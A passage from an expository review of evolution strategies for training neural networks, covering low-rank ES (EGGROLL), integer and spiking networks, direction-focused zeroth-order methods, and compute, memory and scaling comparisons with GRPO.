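Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the copies cheap with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of drawing a full matrix of random changes E for a weight matrix M, they draw two narrow matrices A and B with r columns each and use

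E = ABᵀ/√r.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, but with r = 1, A and B together have only 8,192. For an input u, the copy's output is uMᵀ plus σ/√r × (uB)Aᵀ. All copies share the first multiplication, and the second takes little compute, so every answer can come from a different copy at up to 91 per cent of the speed of ordinary inference. Sarkar and colleagues report a more than hundredfold gain in throughput over plain ES for large models and populations.

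Each change has a low rank, meaning it combines only a few patterns across the matrix, but the average change over many copies doesn't have a low rank. The paper proves that the update approaches the ordinary ES update as the matrices grow, even with r = 1, and that both approach the exact gradient if σ√d, the length of the random changes, shrinks towards zero. The runs above probably don't meet that last condition, since the length is about 84 and shorter changes did worse.

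EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on Countdown when both methods tuned a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. EGGROLL could run 1,024 generations in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO.

EGGROLL can also train networks that are poorly suited to backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues built a small recurrent language model whose weights and calculations use only eight-bit integers. It has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity is the clipping of numbers that fall outside the eight-bit range. Straight-through training would need a stand-in slope for these operations, whereas ES scores the integer network as it is. They trained it from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 copies, and training was stable only because the populations could be so large. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where lower is better and uniform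 guessing gives 8. A 32-bit transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent reached 3.58. Because the two networks have different designs, the gap doesn't show that ES is the better training method for either one, and both are far from being useful language models.

Spiking networks are a harder test. Their neurons add up inputs over time and fire when the total crosses a threshold, so their output is another step function. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, a stand-in slope like those used for rounded weights. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, trained a spiking network with about 149,000 parameters to read handwritten digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera.

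| Method | Test accuracy (per cent) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 94.0 | 0.3 |
| Plain ES | 76.2 | 6.1 |
| EGGROLL, r = 1 | 78.8 | 0.6 |
| EGGROLL, r = 2 | 72.3 | 12.0 |
| EGGROLL, r = 4 | 79.2 | 0.6 |
| EGGROLL, r = 8 | 72.8 | 6.1 |

Each EGGROLL update took a quarter to a half as long as a plain ES update, but training with the surrogate gradient scored 15 points higher. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap to their small budget of 100 updates. They also scored copies by cross-entropy instead of accuracy, so training still relied on a smoother objective. The argument for using ES on spiking networks is that some chips can't run a backward pass, but Patankar and Gowda haven't tested it on such a chip.

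### Choosing better directions

Most random changes have no effect on the reward, so a method that avoided the useless ones would need fewer copies. Hübotter and colleagues use the fact that, for a single example with inputs a, changing a layer's weights by Ψ changes its output by Ψa. Only the part of Ψ that lines up with a has any effect. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part has 1,000 dimensions, out of a million for all the weights.

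Their method, SZO, therefore records the inputs during the forward pass and concentrates the random changes on patterns that are strong in those inputs. A setting, κ, controls the degree of concentration, and at κ = 0 the changes are plain random noise. Agreement with the true gradient improved steadily up to κ = 1 and levelled off at about 2. This concentration introduces a bias towards the strong patterns, which training can correct or keep as a kind of rescaling. The derivation assumes that everything after the layer is differentiable, so it doesn't directly cover a right-or-wrong reward. The experiments used small multilayer and convolutional networks.

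*CurvZO* (2026) changes only some of a language model's weights at each step, picking those where the loss seems to curve most. An unbiased estimate of curvature would become very noisy for weights the method rarely picks, so it uses a biased but stable one.

### Costs and scales

ES takes less computation per answer than a policy gradient. Hoy and colleagues estimate that GRPO needs four times as much arithmetic per answer, mainly because of the backward pass. ES loses this advantage because it needs many more answers, at least 15 times as many in their comparison.

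The memory advantage of ES is more certain. GRPO stores the intermediate values of the forward pass, the gradient, and usually two running averages per weight for the optimiser. Qiu and colleagues' version of ES stores only a random seed for each copy of the model. It adds noise to the weights in place, one layer at a time, and afterwards regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it, so it needs extra memory for only one layer.

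ES is also easy to spread over many machines. Each machine scores its own copies of the model and shares one score per copy, and every machine can then rebuild the update from the scores and the random seeds. With backpropagation, the machines must combine gradients with billions of entries. RandOpt needs to exchange scores only once. Gan and Isola used it on 200 processors to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 70 per cent on Countdown in 3.2 minutes, testing 2,000 copies and having 50 of them vote on the answers.

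None of these studies tuned a model close to the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had 671 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, on short puzzles and a few hundred training questions. Gan and Isola's measurements on models with up to 32 billion parameters suggest that larger models have more nearby weight settings that work well. If so, ES might get easier with size.

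Random weight changes are less effective for pre-training than for tuning. RandOpt achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights, and Sarkar and colleagues needed populations of up to a million copies to pre-train a network of six small layers. Pre-training creates the few directions that matter near a pre-trained model, and all the large models here were pre-trained with backpropagation.
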